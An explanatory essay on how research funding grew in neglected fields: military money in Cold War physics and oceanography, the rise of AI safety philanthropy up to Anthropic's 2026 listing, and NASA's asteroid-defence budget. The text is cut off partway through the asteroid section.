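# How neglected research fields attract funding, and the distortions that followed

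## What does it mean to say that money distorted a field?

People call a research field neglected when they think its money and staff are small compared with the problem it studies. Such a field may get by for decades with a handful of specialists, until a disaster, a rich donor or a change of government brings in more money in a few years than the field had received in its entire history. Researchers who were there before often complain that the money distorted the field's work, and historians have argued for decades over whether these complaints are fair.

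Four fields have gone through this or are going through it now. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent harm from AI systems, especially severe harm from advanced ones. Asteroid defence involves finding asteroids and comets that could hit the Earth and working out how to deflect them. Biodefence and pandemic preparedness covers dangerous germs, whether released deliberately or spreading naturally, and the vaccines, drugs and monitoring that might contain them. Climate science studies how the climate works, how human activity changes it and what is likely to follow.

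Each of the four fields deals with a severe future harm of unknown size or date, and each began on a small budget. Governments pay for most asteroid defence, climate science and biodefence. AI safety gets much of its money from philanthropy, above all from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), and from the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The fields also differ in how well anyone can measure progress. Astronomers can count the asteroids they have found and estimate how many remain. Climate scientists can compare old projections with the temperatures that followed. Biodefence researchers can test a vaccine, though rarely against the attack it is meant to counter. AI safety researchers have no agreed measure of how much their work has improved safety, so it is hard to show whether money helped or harmed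 the field.

### Worse than what?

Money distorts a field when it changes the field's agenda, people, methods or credibility in a way that leaves the field worse at its task than a stated baseline. Most accusations of distortion omit the baseline. There are three possible baselines.

To say that money distorted a field is to compare the field with some baseline. One baseline is the field's own past, before the money came, which is easy to document but a poor guide to how much work a neglected field ought to be doing. Another is what researchers would have chosen to do with the same money and no instructions. Microbiologists appealed to something like this in a 2005 open letter about biodefence grants. Researchers know their subject better than funders do, but their tastes and careers also affect their choices. The last baseline is what the problem needs. The public presumably cares most about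 this one, but it is the hardest to establish, because much of the research would be unnecessary if anyone knew exactly what the problem needed.

A hypothetical case shows how much the answer depends on what the funded work is compared with. Twenty researchers study how old dams fail, on $4 million a year. A dam bursts, and a frightened government raises the budget to $40 million and asks mainly for sensors. Suppose the researchers were also asked how they would have spent $40 million if they could choose freely. Suppose too that an inquiry into past disasters worked out which spending would save the most lives, and found that the most common failure was that warnings never reached the people downstream.

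| $ million a year | Before | After | Researchers' own choice | What the problem needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil mechanics | 2 | 6 | 20 | 5 |
| Sensors | 1.5 | 32 | 14 | 10 |
| Evacuation planning | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 25 |
| Total | 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Every line of work has more money than before, and soil mechanics has three times as much, though its share of the budget fell from half to 15 per cent. A comparison with the past therefore has to specify dollars or shares. The funding is distorted compared with what the researchers would have chosen, because soil mechanics has $14 million less than they would have given it and sensors have $18 million more.

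Compared with what the problem requires, soil mechanics has $1 million too much, and the real shortage is in evacuation planning, which has $23 million too little. The researchers' own plan would have left evacuation planning $19 million short, so only $4 million of the gap comes from the government's preference for sensors, and the other $19 million comes from what dam researchers like to work on.

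Grant totals also don't show what other work lost. If twelve of the twenty researchers had dropped soil mechanics to build sensors, soil mechanics would have three times the money but fewer people who understood it. This is crowding out, in which new funding draws money, people or attention away from other work.

### Military money and American physics

The longest argument about distortion concerns physics in the United States after 1940, and its central issue became the lack of a baseline for comparison. The historian Paul Forman began it with "Behind Quantum Electronics" (1987), an article about the research that produced the maser and the laser. He argued that military funding had turned American physics away from fundamental problems and towards gadgets and techniques.

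Forman counted everything he could, and Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics, picked out the budget figures when he went through the article in a lecture at MIT. From the eve of the Second World War to less than ten years after its end, American funding for basic physics grew by a factor of 25, or about 24 per cent a year for fifteen years. In 1949 defence-related agencies supplied 96 per cent of the money, counting the Atomic Energy Commission, which was civilian in name but ran the nuclear weapons complex. By 1954 their share had risen to 98 per cent, even though the government had set up the civilian National Science Foundation in 1950.

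In 1954 the physics budget was 25 times its prewar size, and 2 per cent of it came from outside defence. A physicist who refused defence money could therefore apply for funds worth roughly half the discipline's entire prewar budget. We cannot tell from these figures what physicists would have worked on if someone else had paid.

Daniel Kevles, another historian of physics, objected that Forman had no undistorted physics with which to compare the real one. In *Cold war and hot physics*, Kevles accepted that defence-related agencies were the principal patrons of the country's civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but he held that physics "flourished" under them. High-energy particle physics grew, as did quantum electronics and microelectronics, which bore directly on national security, and the discipline became more diverse.

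Later historians tested Forman's thesis in quantum electronics and quantum optics, the fields its defenders had treated as model cases. Bromberg's *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) draws on the papers of physicists in those fields and finds that those who worked on military devices were also pursuing fundamental questions. Her main example is Marlan Scully, whose applied and basic research fed each other. One physicist cannot settle what a whole discipline did, and Scully may have been unusually good at combining the two. Still, Bromberg's evidence undercuts an assumption the thesis needs, that time spent on a device is time taken from fundamental physics.

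Gravity physics also poses a problem for Forman, because hardly any branch of physics had less to offer an army. The US Air Force nevertheless supported it intensively from September 1956, through a laboratory at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, according to *A Golden Age of General Relativity?* (2016). Robert Dicke's group at Princeton ran speculative gravity experiments on military money, and often told the agencies about a new line of research only after pursuing it. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016) includes the remark that the military was "absolutely the most wonderful way to get money". The same history suggests that the agencies may have funded the work because it cost little, could do no harm, might prove useful, and kept officers in touch with people whose advice they might want one day. Because the sums were small, the military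 could still have steered the more expensive research at the center of physics.

*A Golden Age of General Relativity?* adds a reason to be careful when comparing any field with its own past. The boom in American relativity research may simply have been part of the general growth of physics after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957.

Forman does have support from an insider. Keith Brueckner, a theoretical physicist who had consulted on nuclear weapons at Los Alamos, said in a lecture at Georgetown that massive support for military research was pulling people away from fundamental problems and making teaching a less attractive career. *Keith Brueckner (1924-2014). A biographical memoir* (2023) places the lecture in his time at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advised the Pentagon, so he was not an outsider who had lost out on grants. This is one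 man's impression, but it concerns where people's effort went, and a 25-fold rise in budgets does not refute it.

Other versions of the charge are looser. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) says that nuclear and particle physics received enormous sums after the war while condensed matter physics, fluid dynamics and nonlinear dynamics were "comparatively starved". A comparatively starved branch could still have grown. With total funding 25 times larger, a branch whose share had dropped to a quarter of its old level would still have had about six times its prewar money. The complaint is also in tension with Forman's, since particle physics is about as far from gadgets as physics gets. The part about fluids has a little anecdotal support. In *Even underwater, money talks*, Prescod-Weinstein (2022) recalls a physics and astronomy degree that taught virtually nothing about them,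 but this is one person's degree, and many things shape a curriculum.

Kevles's reply also has a weakness. If there is no undistorted physics, then no patron could ever have damaged physics, whatever it paid for, and that is hard to believe. His objection works against one baseline, an ideal physics that would have developed by itself if the generals had stayed away. It does not work against a comparison with what physicists themselves wanted, and Brueckner's lecture is evidence of what they wanted. The growth of physics under military patronage also does not show that nothing important was lost.

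Nobody can say what physics needed, because it has no single problem to solve. Need is easier to judge in the four fields that prepare for a named harm. An asteroid survey that misses half of the dangerous asteroids has failed at a definite task, whatever its astronomers would have preferred to do.

Later work was calmer in tone. Heyck and Kaiser (2010), in their *Introduction* to a set of essays on Cold War science, granted that federal and often military money had made all kinds of research possible, but found that neither its source nor its scale had determined the results. One of their examples is a military-funded project that interviewed refugees from the Soviet Union and concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. Evidence that money influenced which topics a field studied therefore does not show that it influenced the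 findings.

Historians still argue about this partly because of the word "distorting," which was Forman's term. In *Defending Cold War Science*, Wolfe describes a meeting at which historians heard even the phrase "Cold War social science" as an accusation against colleagues and mentors. Wolfe largely sides with Forman on the facts. She calls the effects of military funding pervasive and pernicious, and notes that most of the money came with conditions even when the patron was not closely involved. But she criticises the method of following the money, because it confines historians to subjects that interested the military and leaves out vast areas of science that did not. The method is especially likely to miss unfunded work, which leaves no grant files.

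### What the US Navy left unstudied

Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, looked for that missing work in *Science on a Mission* (2021), a history of American oceanographers funded by the US Navy. According to the book's summary in IsisCB, a bibliography of the history of science, the navy's money produced important domains of knowledge but also lasting "domains of ignorance". Watkins and Ohnesorge, in a 2023 review also titled *Science on a Mission*, sort her cases into six kinds of influence. Together, these affect the four things money can change in a field: its agenda, its people, its epistemic norms and its credibility. Epistemic norms are a field's working rules for what counts as evidence, who checks it and how disagreement is handled.

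The navy's money had both good and bad effects on what oceanographers studied. Rapid temperature changes along the thermocline, the layer of the sea where warm surface water gives way to cold, interfered with sonar, so the navy paid oceanographers to study a part of the ocean that, in Oreskes's words, "just about everyone else had ignored". That work produced an influential model of deep ocean circulation. Deep-sea research done with submarine warfare and salvage in mind led to the discovery of hydrothermal vents, the hot springs of the sea floor. The submersible Alvin, which the navy funded for underwater warfare and rescue, was later used for basic science.

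Marine biology fell outside the navy's mission, and oceanography sidelined it almost entirely. This became a problem when physical oceanographers proposed to track the warming of the sea by sending sound through it. Public and political pressure forced them to find out first how the noise would affect marine mammals, and hardly anyone had done such research. The navy, whose own equipment made noise underwater, had little reason to fund it. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* gives the giant squid as another example of neglect. Japanese scientists took the first underwater images of a live one in 2004, and the review argues that such images could have been taken much sooner.

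If distortion is judged by what the ocean sciences turned out to need, this is a better case than anything in the dispute over physics, because Oreskes can name the missing knowledge and the moment when somebody wanted it. It is less certain that the navy caused the gap. Its money distorted the agenda only if someone else would have paid for the biology, or if oceanographers with a free hand would have done it. There is some evidence for the second possibility. In the Woods Hole Palace Revolt, scientists at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts protested against the navy's influence and a drift away from basic science. But their colleagues disagreed about the right balance, and the protest was about basic science in general rather than whales. It does seem clear that a gap in one funder's interests does far more damage when that funder pays for nearly everything, because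 no other funder is there to fill it.

Secrecy affected both who could do the research and how scientists shared and checked knowledge. Only US citizens could get clearance to see classified data, so everyone else was excluded from some of the research. Oceanographers with clearance could not discuss what they knew with the wider scientific community, and Oreskes argues that this slowed the acceptance of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates. Some got around the rules by publishing deliberately coarse maps of the sea floor, which showed the overall picture without revealing the measurements behind it. Secrecy is the clearest harm in the book because identifying it doesn't require guessing how the money might otherwise have been spent. The data existed, and the people who could have checked them never saw them. The navy's defenders can fairly reply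 that much of the data would not have existed without the navy. Even partial access to the data left the field better off than it had been.

Credibility also suffered, though this is harder to see. A senior administrator at Woods Hole campaigned for burying nuclear waste in the seabed, a policy that would have kept his research programme relevant, and disputed or disregarded evidence that it would be unsafe. Oceanographers liked to say that they had "painted their projects blue", relabelling existing pure science as navy business to qualify for funding. Oreskes argues that the projects had been military in purpose and that the scientists later remembered them as pure. Her explanations include self-delusion, a wish to look trustworthy, and a sincere anti-communism that made the navy's priorities seem natural at the time.

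Oreskes does not try to judge whether the navy's influence was legitimate, but her finding about memory weakens one of the three baselines, because the usual way to learn what researchers would have chosen is to ask them. Watkins and Ohnesorge raise a similar problem for philosophers who hope to make scientists' values transparent through testimony, since an institution that dominates a field's funding can also alter that testimony. Letters, protests and rejected proposals from the time are safer evidence than what scientists recall after a career supported by that funding.

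## How did AI safety grow from a few researchers to over a billion dollars a year?

AI safety is young enough that anyone can trace its funding through grant lists and announcements instead of people's memories. In the 2000s the field had hardly any money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and a small Californian nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was trying to work out how to make a superhumanly capable machine safe. Both relied on small donations. A handful of similar institutes joined them over the next decade.

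### One large donor

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. An open letter followed, and Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million, which it used to start a research grant programme. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began funding the field the same year. It was giving away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and shared the outlook of effective altruism (EA), a movement that directs giving and careers to wherever its members estimate they will do the most good.

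Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety came to $1.2 million in 2015, $6.6 million in 2016 and $43 million in 2017. Most of the 2017 increase came from one $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, which later built ChatGPT. Without it, the 2017 total is $13 million. Whether the grant counts as AI safety funding depends on what one thinks OpenAI did with the money.

By 2021 the figure was $82 million. Other donors were appearing too. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) since 2019, and cryptocurrency holders made large gifts in 2021, including about $20 million to MIRI and $665 million to FLI. Tallies of AI safety funding usually leave out the FLI gift, which is reasonable because a gift to an institute is not yet research funding. FLI's published grants for 2025 total $7 million.

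Much of the early money went to people more than to projects. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation had mainly funded training programmes and new research centres, because at first both talent and a clear strategy were in short supply. His example is a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a students' side project with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The project became MATS, a research training programme that now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) includes an estimate that about 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022, 300 of them on technical research.

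### The year of FTX

In February 2022 a second very rich donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, opened the FTX Future Fund. He was the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a leading backer of EA. The fund gave AI safety projects about $32 million between February and August, and itemised grants account for $19 million of that. The grants ranged from $30,000 in prizes at a computer vision conference to $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant. The fund gave about $5 million a month, not far below Open Philanthropy's rate in 2021.

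FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Future Fund shut down. Projects that had hired people because they were promised grants never received the money. Some that had already been paid had to return their grants, because the bankruptcy process covered payments made after 11 August. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. The field had lost one of several donors, but the loss was sudden and fell hardest on the organisations that had relied on its pledges.

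### Governments come in

ChatGPT came out in the same month that FTX collapsed, and governments reacted to it quickly. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on the large models behind such products. This was more than twice what Open Philanthropy granted for AI safety in all of 2023, about $46 million by its public list. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States set up its own institute, and its National Science Foundation announced $20 million of grants over two years. Canada, Australia and ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, followed. Publicly itemised money from these bodies came to roughly $310 million by the middle of 2026, about half of it for the British institute.

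The table lists the main sums in order. The public figures for this funder changed in scope, so the second column is not one continuous series. The third column shows what each figure counts.

| Year | Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving ($ million) | What that figure counts | Other money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.2 | Technical safety | Musk's $10 million to FLI |
| 2016 | 6.6 | Technical safety | – |
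| 2017 | 43 | Technical safety, including $30 million to OpenAI | – |
| 2021 | 82 | Technical safety | Cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI and FLI |
| 2022 | No matching figure | – | FTX Future Fund, about $32 million |
| 2023 | 46 | AI safety grants on its public list | UK taskforce, £100 million announced; SFF, $33 million |
| 2024 | 168 | Technical safety, security and field-building | SFF, $41 million |
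| 2025 | 351 | Technical safety, security and field-building | About $157 million from other grantmakers |
| 2026 | Over 1,000 expected | Technical safety, security and field-building | About $850 million expected from other grantmakers |

### The jump

Coefficient Giving's commitments more than doubled in 2025 and are on course to nearly triple in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, $1 million more than in all of 2025. The figures for 2024 to 2026 come from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). Field-building here means courses, fellowships, new organisations and other spending meant to enlarge a field rather than answer one research question.

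In the letter he published in March, Berger warned that Coefficient Giving's AI funding might not "increase dramatically in 2026", because his staff might spend their time helping to found new organisations that could use money in later years. Six months later, they were helping to found new organisations and also giving away much more money. Coefficient Giving had approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, which was its largest AI safety grant so far. It had also cut the number of people who must sign off a typical grant to two, and had approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking to him.

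Manifund, a platform for public grantmaking, keeps a running list of the other funders. The table gives column totals for the November edition, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 |
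| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

By these figures, philanthropic money for AI safety more than tripled in a year. The field also became somewhat less dependent on one donor, Coefficient Giving, which supplied 72 per cent of the total in 2025 and 54 per cent in 2026. That is still a large share for one organisation, though Coefficient Giving dominates AI safety far less than the US Navy dominated oceanography.

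The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain of the large figures in the table. The foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In June 2026 it was working to finalise more than $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience, which covers biological and cyber defence, the safety of AI models and AI's effect on young people. By 1 November it had not published the list of grants, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money is for AI safety in the sense used here. Across all its programmes, including medical research, it had approved over $750 million of grant agreements by late September and paid out nearly $200 million.

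In October, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, promised computing power instead of money for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The computing power was "valued at $250 million" over five years, or $50 million a year if spread evenly, at a price Nvidia set. Manifund leaves it out of the totals. Computing time helps researchers who cannot afford it, but they cannot use it to pay salaries.

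### Why no two totals agree

Public sources give four different totals for what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025, depending on what they count. Its technical AI safety team gave $157 million. The grants it listed publicly under its Navigating Transformative AI fund came to $324 million. It reported spending $351 million on technical safety, security and field-building. Manifund got $409 million by combining the Navigating Transformative AI fund with a second fund that covers global catastrophic risks more generally.

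Estimates made before 2025 usually put this funder at about $50 million a year, but its own figure for 2024 is $168 million. The same difference in scope explains most of the gap. According to Berger's letter, the technical team gave $46 million in 2024. The other $122 million went to security and field-building, which a narrow count of research grants would mostly miss. The technical team's total matches the outside estimates only roughly, because the $46 million that outsiders counted for 2023 included some groups that do little technical research.

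Estimates of yearly funding also differ because some count commitments, the money promised in grants that often last several years, while others count the money paid out each year. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Counted as commitments, these grants add about $138 million to the 2026 total. Counted as payments, they add about $58 million if the money is paid out evenly. Counting commitments therefore overstates what researchers can spend in 2026, and it will understate what they can spend in later years unless new commitments keep coming.

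In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. A contemporary estimate put EA donors' total AI safety spending that year at about $40 million, so it must have spread the Georgetown grant over its five years or left it out.

Grantees also count commitments. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces the commitments that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, won in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others. Adding that sum to the funders' own totals would count the money twice.

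Double counting has little effect on the 2026 total. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and makes small grants out of what it raises, so the same dollar can appear in two rows of the table. Moskovitz personally supplied $29 million of SFF's main round in 2026 and is also Coefficient Giving's main donor. Even if all of his money in that round, and all the money from the five funds that mostly pass on other people's money, were duplicates, removing it would cut the total by about $137 million, to $1.7 billion.

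Uncertainty about individual funders matters at least as much as double counting. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimated Longview Philanthropy's 2026 giving at $354 million by doubling the half-year rise in a running total on its website, from $89 million to $266 million. The November edition lowered the estimate to $200 million, based on a recruitment page that Longview has since taken down. This $154 million reduction is larger than all the plausible double counting combined.

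Public databases instead undercount grants. By autumn 2026, Coefficient Giving's list for Navigating Transformative AI showed $241 million of grants for the year, less than the organisation said it had committed in August alone. The list omitted the grants for Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute, which total $240 million. Grants also change date or category after publication. The second fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks.

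All of these counts leave out what frontier AI companies spend on their own safety research, which they do not publish. The best public method multiplies the size of a company's safety team by typical pay, then doubles the result to cover overheads. Around 2023, this gave an estimate of $32 million a year for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, with a range from $19 million to $54 million. The estimate assumed that Anthropic had 10 to 40 safety researchers among 164 employees. Anthropic now has about 5,300 employees, so the old figure is a poor guide to current spending. Headcounts also leave out computing time, which may cost more than staff. Company spending might well exceed all the philanthropy in the table, but nobody outside the companies can check.

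### Anthropic's billions

The largest sums in current discussions of AI safety funding have not yet been given. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledge at $37.8 billion in March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the latest private share price in October and put it at $79 billion. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November at $83 a share, which made the same pledge worth $112 billion, about three times the March estimate.

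The pledge's value can fall as easily as it rises. The founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, so each $10 change in the share price moves the pledge by about $13.5 billion, and the price swung by more than $30 in the first three days of trading. The pledge is also not binding. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) quotes Anthropic's filing with the US stock market regulator, which leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open.

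Two other sets of Anthropic shares come with firmer commitments. The company has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund has no timetable for spending them. About half of the staff have joined a scheme in which Anthropic matches the shares they donate, at three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Canelakes reports a *TechCrunch* estimate that the fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares were together worth $156 billion at about $95 a share. The estimate excludes the founders' pledge.

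Little of this can move yet. Most shareholders are barred from selling for up to 180 days after the listing, a period called a lock-up. It runs to mid-May 2027 but could end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results. Many staff cannot sell or give away most of their shares before the spring. The founders are locked in for up to a year, though part of their holdings will be free after about 180 days. Once the shares are free, donors can put them into donor-advised funds, accounts that give immediate tax relief and set no deadline for passing the money to a charity. A company can also record a charitable expense long before charities receive the money. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes a non-cash expense for charitable giving in the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors.

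Anthropic's seven founders each sold about $280 million of shares in the company's listing, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Together, they made nearly $2 billion before tax, slightly more than the estimated total for AI safety philanthropy in 2026. The company had already let staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February. It is not publicly known how much of the proceeds from these sales has gone to charity.

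Anthropic itself had given much less by 23 November, and mostly to causes that had little to do with AI safety research. Canelakes lists $200 million to study and address the effects of AI on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help them use AI, and $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area, the first $500,000 of which went to recipients such as a food bank and a winter shelter. The gift closest to safety is $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but that is political spending and none of it pays for research. The Public Benefit Fund had not paid out any money.

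Forecasts for the next few years vary widely, largely because they measure different things. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe calculated in May that the valuations of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* covers only giving to effective-altruist causes, but most of those, such as malaria nets, cash for poor households and farm animal welfare, are not AI safety. If 5 per cent of Ransohoff's $37 billion went to AI safety, it would double this year's philanthropic total for the field, while 1 per cent would add a fifth. There is no good evidence about which share is more realistic, because the donors have not chosen where to give.

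The sceptics quoted in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) doubt that donors will give quickly more than they doubt donors' sincerity. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks AI donors may feel more urgency than earlier generations, but he finds that few technology executives have ever "emptied the safe". Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, says philanthropic money is hard to spend well. The memory of FTX also makes charities cautious, but Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens and follows EA funding closely, says that if Anthropic's shares collapsed, future gifts would shrink but nobody could claw back those already made, because the donors had earned their shares honestly.

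### What drove it

Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for its speed. Many experts now expect AI to transform the economy and society sooner than they once did, perhaps within a few years. Coefficient Giving also wants organisations to grow before the new philanthropic money arrives, because they need time to hire, so a dollar now is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. On the first reason, Berger writes in his letter that he began each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow, and each year people who expected transformative AI soon were closer than he was. He also notes that this kind of extrapolation can drive bubbles.

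These are a funder's explanations of its own conduct, and the dates only partly support them. Government funding rose soon after ChatGPT's release, but this funder's technical safety team gave only $46 million in 2024, two years later, which suggests that visible progress was not enough to increase its giving. According to Berger, better models made safety experiments more practical in early 2025, so the work became limited by money and people instead of ideas. The team published a long list of projects it wanted, simplified its approvals and more than tripled its giving in a year. The later jump also required willing donors, and Berger described Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, as eager to give faster.

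Most of the 2026 money comes from people who were already giving or who grew rich on AI. An edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from before November noted that AI's prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly converted donors. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. The AI boom that made the field look urgent also paid for much of its expansion, which raises a question about the field's independence.

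Spending on AI itself grew faster. Anthropic's revenue for January to June 2026 was $16.3 billion, against $1.2 billion for the same six months of 2025. Its first-half revenue was about twice the full year's philanthropy for AI safety in 2025 and almost nine times as much in 2026, even though the philanthropy had more than tripled. In November, investors paid $81 billion for Anthropic's shares in a single listing, about 44 times what the funders on Manifund's list together expect to give this year.

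## Why did asteroid defence stay poor for decades and then get funded?

NASA leads the world's asteroid defence, so readers can follow the field's funding in one line of the agency's budget, whereas AI safety funding is hard to add up because its totals overlap. The money pays astronomers to search for near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets that come within 30 million miles of the Earth's orbit, and to keep observing each one until they can calculate whether it might hit. It also pays engineers to look for ways of pushing an asteroid off course. So far they have tried one in space, crashing a spacecraft into the asteroid.

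The danger an asteroid poses depends on its size. In February 2013 an object 18 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, blowing out windows and injuring more than 1,000 people. An asteroid the size of a football stadium could destroy a city.

### From $4 million a year to $300 million

NASA began a sustained search for near-Earth objects in 1998 and spent $3 million to $5 million a year on it for the next twelve years. In 2005 Congress told the agency to find 90 per cent of those at least 140 metres across by 2020, but provided no money for this, and for five more years the search cost less than travel by NASA's headquarters staff.

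That comparison comes from Casey Dreier, chief of space policy at the Planetary Society, a nonprofit that campaigns for space exploration. In *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019), he compared what the White House requested each year with what NASA received. The table gives some of his figures. Each US fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ million) | Received ($ million) |
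|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 2015 | 40 | 40 |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 |

Spending on asteroid defence rose about 42-fold, from $3.3 million in 2008 to $137.8 million in 2023, and has more than doubled since. In its *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025), NASA requested $304.2 million for fiscal 2026, including $266.3 million for a single project, NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will search for asteroids by the heat they give off. Congress gave the telescope $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*.

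### Dreier's explanation

The case for searching for asteroids was no stronger in 2010 than in 2005, so Dreier looked for another change that could explain the funding. He compared the dates of close approaches and impacts with those of the laws and budget requests that followed. The table below is a shortened version of his.

| Year | Event | Law or policy | NASA's yearly request |
|---|---|---|---|
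| 1989 | Asteroid Asclepius passes close to the Earth | – | None |
| 1990 | Discovery of the Chicxulub crater in Mexico | Congress orders a study of a possible search | None |
| 1994 | A comet hits Jupiter | The House asks for a survey of objects over 1 km | None |
| 1998 | *Armageddon* and *Deep Impact* in cinemas | NASA begins its search | About $4 million |
| 2004 | Close approach of the asteroid Apophis | – | About $4 million |
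| 2005 | – | Congress sets the 140-metre target | About $4 million |
| 2013 | Chelyabinsk explosion | – | $20 million |
| 2014 | – | The House repeats the target and calls for a budget to meet it | $40 million |

Scares tended to bring new policy within a year or two, but funding requests stayed at about $4 million through the Apophis approach and the 2005 law. Dreier's slides for The Planetary Society, *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*, conclude that "External events drive policy" and "Internal events drive funding". If he is right, asteroid defence differs from disease research, where outbreaks bring money.

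The internal events began in 2009, when a committee reviewing human spaceflight judged NASA's plan to return to the Moon unsustainable and suggested visiting a near-Earth asteroid instead. The next budget request proposed cancelling the Moon programme and sought five times as much money to search for asteroids, some of which might be "destinations and resources for our exploration of the solar system". In 2010 President Obama directed NASA to send people to an asteroid by 2025. The second jump, to $40 million, came with the Asteroid Redirect Mission, a plan to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to explore. NASA needed to find a suitable asteroid first, and gave that as a reason for doubling the search budget.

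The third jump in funding came from a laboratory that needed work. The Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) was a plan to hit an asteroid with a spacecraft and measure how far its orbit moved. Congress started paying for it in fiscal 2017, two years before NASA formally proposed it. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which was to manage DART, was finishing a solar probe and had no other planetary mission to follow. When NASA adopted DART, its budget request for asteroid defence tripled to $150 million.

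Dreier has stronger evidence that human spaceflight drove funding for the search than that Congress funded DART to support the laboratory. NASA's own budget documents link the search to human spaceflight, whereas he infers Congress's motive from the timing and the laboratory's location. Even the documents should be read with some care, because agencies write justifications to persuade, and the 2011 request also cited a new National Research Council report that made the scientific case for a bigger search. The two budget jumps coincided with two changes in spaceflight policy, which suggests a connection but can't show what NASA would have requested if astronauts had kept going to the Moon.

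### Did Chelyabinsk or Congress bring the money?

People who work on asteroid defence often give Chelyabinsk more credit. Lindley Johnson, then NASA's planetary defence officer, called it a "cosmic wake-up call" in NASA's account of the event. B612 Foundation's *How the Chelyabinsk Blast Changed the Way Humanity Deals with Asteroid Threats* says the explosion corrected a tongue-in-cheek attitude to the subject that had developed after the film *Armageddon*. EarthSky's *NASA on asteroid defense* reported that the House science committee held a hearing on threats from space within five weeks of the explosion.

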